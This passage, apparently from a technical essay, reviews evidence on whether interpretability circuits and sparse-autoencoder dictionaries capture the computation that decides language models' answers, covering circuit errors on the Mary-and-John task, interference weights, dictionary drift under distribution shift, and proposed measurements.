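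The computation left out of a circuit can also decide the answer on familiar inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested this by checking whether circuits reproduce a network's mistakes. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 ordinary sentences of the Mary and John type. The researchers ran four circuits on those 884 sentences and on a sample of 10,000 that the network got right, and counted how often each circuit chose the same name as the network. One circuit was the original, with 26 heads, and automated methods had found the other three. Three of the four methods, including Edge Pruning, which learns which connections to keep, selected circuits to match the network's output probabilities, whether or not its answer was right.

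The table gives the results when averages replaced everything outside the circuit. The last two columns are from a control for narrow margins.

| Circuit | Agreement on right answers | Agreement on errors | Right answers, matched margins | Errors, matched margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
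| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

The control was needed because many errors are near-ties, which a slight inaccuracy in a circuit can reverse. The researchers therefore matched errors with right answers that the network had given by a similar margin, to within 0.1 logits, and could do so for 805 of the 884 errors. Narrow margins explained some of the gap, especially for EAP-IG, but a large gap remained for every circuit. It also remained when they replaced the activity outside the circuit in two other ways.

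The problem did not show in the average scores. The original circuit recovered 95.6% of the network's average lead and, by the figures above, agreed with the network on about 98.8% of all sentences. But about 60% of the disagreements fell on the 0.9% of sentences that the network got wrong. If a change of distribution made such sentences half of all inputs, and the circuit's rate of agreement on each kind of sentence stayed the same, disagreement would rise from about 1.2% to 43%. The probability-ratio bound allows for this kind of concentration.

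The gap was less consistent on other tasks. For multiple-choice science questions, it shrank in several settings when the researchers compared right answers and errors with similar margins. In one setting with Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit agreed with the model on 80.0% of all right answers, but on only 46.7% of those with narrow margins, compared with 54.9% of errors. On a task about Python documentation, one EAP-IG circuit reproduced errors slightly better than right answers. Some circuits therefore fail to reproduce errors only because they are unreliable when margins are narrow, whereas the circuits for Mary and John omit something more specific.

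The rarity of errors in the data used to find circuits does not fully explain the gap. Another language model, Gemma 2, gave wrong answers to 38.4% of the science questions used in the search, but a circuit with 1% of its connections still preserved 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its errors. For the Mary and John task, giving errors half the weight in an ACDC search raised the circuit's agreement with the model on errors from 9.3% to 37.0%, but reduced agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

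### How left-out heads change the answer

The researchers then looked for the missing computation. They searched 3,574 possible additions to the original circuit, each one attention head at one position in the sentence, and kept 63. On 26,000 new sentences, where the model made 225 errors, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, compared with 14.2% for the original. Agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%.

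A larger circuit naturally resembles the network more closely, so the researchers also tried random additions with the same structure. These reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors. Shifting the circuit's output towards the repeated name, by an amount that caused the same loss of agreement on right answers, reproduced 20.4%. The selected heads therefore carry information about which sentences the network gets wrong. But the improvement required adding 63 parts to a circuit of 26, which made the explanation much less simple.

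In one of the errors, Courtney gives a bone to Sara, and the network answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". The added heads pass information about the object, here the bone, to heads in the original circuit that normally suppress the repeated name. This changes the signal those heads send to the copying heads, which then copy "Courtney". Changing this signal alone in the original circuit produced 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When the researchers replaced the information about the object with information from the word "snack", the answer became correct in 107 of the 137 cases. Other added heads change how the network represents the right name before the copying heads process it, which was enough to produce 35 of the errors.

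These results show where the formula s(x) = m(x) + r(x) is too simple. Suppose a copying head in the circuit gives "Sara" a lead over "Courtney" equal to 5 times the difference between its weights on the two names. With 80% of its weight on "Sara" and 20% on "Courtney", the lead is 3. If a head left out of the circuit changes those weights to 40% and 60%, the lead becomes −1. Subtraction then gives a remainder r(x) of −4, although the left-out head affected the lead only by changing the copying head's weights.

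We can define r(x) as the network's output minus the output of the circuit run alone. But we can't bound r(x) just by adding up what the left-out parts write directly to the output, because even a weak signal from those parts may change the result of a step inside the circuit. A bound must also cover these indirect effects.

The earlier *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) also found that the object matters. The study ran three published circuits on a million combinations of an ordinary input and a second input that supplied the replacement signals, looking for the largest differences between the circuit's probabilities and the network's. For the Mary and John circuit, many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. The paper suggests that parts of the network outside the circuit may be inactive in most contexts and become active when romantic objects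 appear. The circuit for comparing years did much better, and its most likely answer matched the network's even in its ten worst cases.

All these errors and worst cases came from the usual templates for each task, so they are evidence about familiar inputs. They show that computation left out of the circuit can decide an answer and that its influence can depend on a single word, but not how often this happens on unfamiliar inputs, where the circuit's heads may also behave differently. The networks trained on brackets that ended up following the first-symbol rule are stronger evidence of a takeover, since that rule appeared only on unfamiliar strings.

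### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders can measure a remainder directly. At a chosen layer, the autoencoder approximates the network's activity x, a list of numbers, by adding up a few directions from a learned dictionary. Whatever the approximation misses is the error:

$$\text{error}(x) = x - \text{reconstruction}(x)$$

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of this error can be predicted from x, so it is not just random noise. They collected about 247,000 examples of internal activity from language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, used 150,000 of them to fit linear formulas that predict the error from the activity, and tested the formulas on the rest. Across different autoencoders, the formulas explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared size, but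 less of the error itself, including its direction (15% to 72%).

The errors also persisted in larger autoencoders, which mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Adding directions to the dictionary reduced the part of the error that a linear formula could predict. In the middle layers, the other part stayed roughly constant if the number of directions used at a time did not change. Engels and colleagues infer that this part contains fewer features that a bigger dictionary would eventually learn than the predictable part does. Both parts still raised the network's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

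The error's predictability makes it unlikely to be mere noise, but doesn't show that it is harmful. Nor does it show that the same formula would work on unfamiliar inputs, because the test examples came from the same collection of text as those used to fit the formula. Researchers don't need the formula to monitor a new input, since they can compute the error by subtraction. An unusually large error would mean that the dictionary describes less of the network's activity than usual, though a small error in an important direction could also change the network's answer.

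Earlier experiments had suggested that these errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same size. Engels and colleagues report that later work found no such difference when the changes were more realistic, moving the activity in the direction of the difference between two real examples. The errors are therefore worse than random noise but seem no worse than ordinary variation in what the network represents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, similarly warn against dismissing what doesn't fit the method. Sparse autoencoders favour components that are rarely active, so researchers had suspected that frequently active ones were accidents of training. Sun and colleagues found that these components persist and often represent something meaningful.

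### Interference weights

Some of the remainder may consist of connections that serve no purpose. A network has to represent many more things than it has separate dimensions for, so their representations overlap and unrelated things can end up strongly connected. Researchers call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the network's behaviour. Anthropic's researchers found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

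*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) measured what individual connections do in a much smaller network. Nicholas Turner and colleagues at Anthropic trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, then rewrote it as a network of direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. The transformer passes all its information through a list of 256 numbers, but the rewritten version has about 331 million connections. Training could not set each connection independently, because there was less than one parameter for every hundred connections.

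The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection does little damage because other parts of the network outweigh it. For example, the network correctly predicts "E" after "IN" when it completes "ACETYLCHOLINE".

The researchers scored each connection's effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the output probabilities on average over about 537 million tokens of training text. They then removed connections, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text from the same source.

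| Connections removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

An increase in loss of 0.011 nats (the unit when we use natural logarithms) is equivalent to giving each correct token about 1% less probability, so most connections hardly matter on ordinary text. However, the remaining 30% is still about 99 million connections, or 34 times the number of parameters in the original network, so removing ineffective connections did not reveal a small mechanism.

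The study measured the effects of these connections only on the training distribution, so we can only infer whether they matter on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a connection adds 3 to the score of "utions" while other paths subtract 8. The network will not predict "utions", and the connection will look ineffective. But if the other paths subtract only 1 in an unfamiliar context, the score will be +2. Training does little to prevent this, because it corrects connections only for their effects on training text. However, the other paths might still outweigh the connection on unfamiliar text.

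### When shifted activity leaves the dictionary behind

More direct evidence about dictionaries of features comes from *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a change of distribution rotates the main directions of a network's activity away from those the dictionary covers. If a dictionary covers only one direction and the network's activity lies at an angle θ to it, the dictionary misses a share sin²θ of the activity's squared size. That share is 3% at 10 degrees and 75% at 60 degrees.

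For real networks, Lim and colleagues compared the 64 most important directions in the dictionary with the 64 most important directions in the activity. If Π is the matrix that projects onto a set of directions, the distance between the two sets is

$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\text{activity}} - \Pi_{\text{dictionary}} \rVert_F$$

The distance is 0 when both span the same space and about 11.3 when they have nothing in common. They prove that a larger distance raises the minimum and maximum amount of activity that the dictionary's main directions can miss, compared with the best 64 directions. In a small artificial network, the distance and the dictionary's actual error both rose steadily as the shift grew.

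They also tested whether the features that a dictionary identifies as important still affect the output. Their score is the drop in the predicted token's logit when they remove the top 32 features, divided by the change from removing all features. The score can exceed 1 because other features may push the logit down. The table shows results for transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input.

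| Text | GPT-2 small: distance | GPT-2 small: feature effect | Pythia-1.4B: distance | Pythia-1.4B: feature effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5.89 | 1.01 | 7.73 | 0.75 |
| Newer web pages | 6.17 | 1.02 | 8.72 | 1.09 |
| Financial filings | 9.79 | 1.03 | 10.75 | 0.83 |
| Prompts that induce false statements | 9.97 | 0.74 | 10.46 | 1.02 |

The distance grew in every case, but the features' effect on the output did not consistently shrink. That effect fell clearly in only one of the six comparisons with familiar text, and in Pythia it was higher on all three kinds of new text. The growth in distance is therefore well supported, but whether explanations generally become less faithful depends on the measure. For sparse autoencoders, the distance was already close to its maximum on familiar text, so it had little room to grow.

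Lim and colleagues can partly repair a dictionary by rotating its directions towards those in the new activity and then adjusting them to fit. This takes about 2,000 unlabelled examples of new activity and less than three seconds for the two smaller models. On the prompts that induce false statements, the full repair raised the feature effect for GPT-2 small from 0.74 to 0.96. The rotation alone reduced the distance to zero but lowered the feature effect to 0.44, so better geometric alignment does not guarantee a better explanation. The full repair also improved scores on familiar text, so some of its benefit is unrelated to the shift. Researchers need examples from the new distribution before they can start the repair, so it can't justify confidence in advance.

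A poorer dictionary also doesn't mean that the network's behaviour has changed. The network may still handle financial filings well by using directions that the dictionary lacks. The explanation would then have failed because it leaves out computation that helps to produce the right answer.

### Is the remainder mostly noise?

Someone who trusts simple mechanisms can reply that every trained network contains a lot of clutter, but its small, unrelated contributions mostly cancel. In the earlier example, 10,000 errors of size 0.01 typically summed to about 1. Regularisation also removes much of what serves no purpose. On this view, the remaining computation is unlikely to overturn a mechanism's lead of 5.

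Some evidence suggests that the computation left out does not take over. The tiny language model performed almost as well after the researchers removed most of its connections. The circuit for comparing years held up even in its worst cases. When Rai and colleagues tested circuits for continuing a repeated sequence on other versions of the task, all nine pairs transferred in both directions. Certified circuits were also stable when Anani and colleagues repeated the search on shifted images, although results varied widely for a set of anomalous images.

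The cancellation argument depends on the contributions being unrelated, and even a weak relation between them can make a large difference. If n contributions each have a typical size σ and every pair has correlation ρ, their sum has a typical size of

$$\sigma\sqrt{n\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

For n = 10,000 and σ = 0.01, this gives the sum a standard deviation of 1 when ρ is zero and about 10 when ρ is 0.01. If the sum follows a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that it overturns a lead of 5 rises from about one in 3.5 million to about 31%. An unfamiliar input could create such a correlation by changing many contributions in the same direction. Researchers would therefore have to check that the contributions remain uncorrelated on unfamiliar inputs, because cancellation on familiar ones does not establish this.

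The measured remainders are also not all noise. Random additions to the Mary and John circuit reproduced far fewer errors than the selected heads did, and the errors of sparse autoencoders are partly predictable. Most of the parts left out may be noise, as the reply suggests, but the few that depend systematically on the input could still determine the answer.

Regularisation removes some unused computation. The first-symbol rule, for example, survived only in bracket networks trained without weight decay. Interference weights may be harder to remove. The connection from "IN" to "utions" results from parameters that the network also uses for other predictions, so weight decay cannot shrink it separately, and removing it could make those predictions worse. Anthropic's researchers trained their tiny model without weight decay, so their results do not show how much interference weight decay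 would have removed.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The most informative test of interference weights would remove the 70% of connections that are least effective on familiar text and measure the loss on unfamiliar text. If the loss again rose by only about 0.01 nats, and the worst individual tokens were little affected, those connections would be harmless there too. A much larger increase would show that the network relies on some of them. A fall in the loss would show that they do more harm there than on familiar text. Repeating the experiment on networks that differ only in weight decay would show whether weight decay helps.

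For circuits, researchers would need to compare the circuit's answer with the network's on each unfamiliar input and count how often the left-out computation reverses the circuit's answer, which an average lead can't show. They should count separately for inputs the network gets right and wrong, as *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* recommends, and match the two groups by margin. They could also check whether the 63 additions chosen using familiar errors reproduce errors on new kinds of sentence. If so, the same left-out computation would be responsible in both settings, and researchers could include it in the explanation.

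Each comparison should use more than one method of replacing the left-out activity, because the misranking that Geng and colleagues measured depended on the method. If a reversal appears only when zeros replace that activity, the test itself may have caused it. Restoring a few left-out parts at a time and checking whether the full network's answer returns gives better evidence that those parts are responsible.

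Researchers need to test enough inputs to find rare reversals. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many random inputs it takes to estimate the upper end of the range of disagreement. With 1,049 inputs, researchers can be 95% confident that disagreement on at least 99% of all inputs from the same distribution is below the sample's 99.5th percentile, but it could be much higher on the rest.
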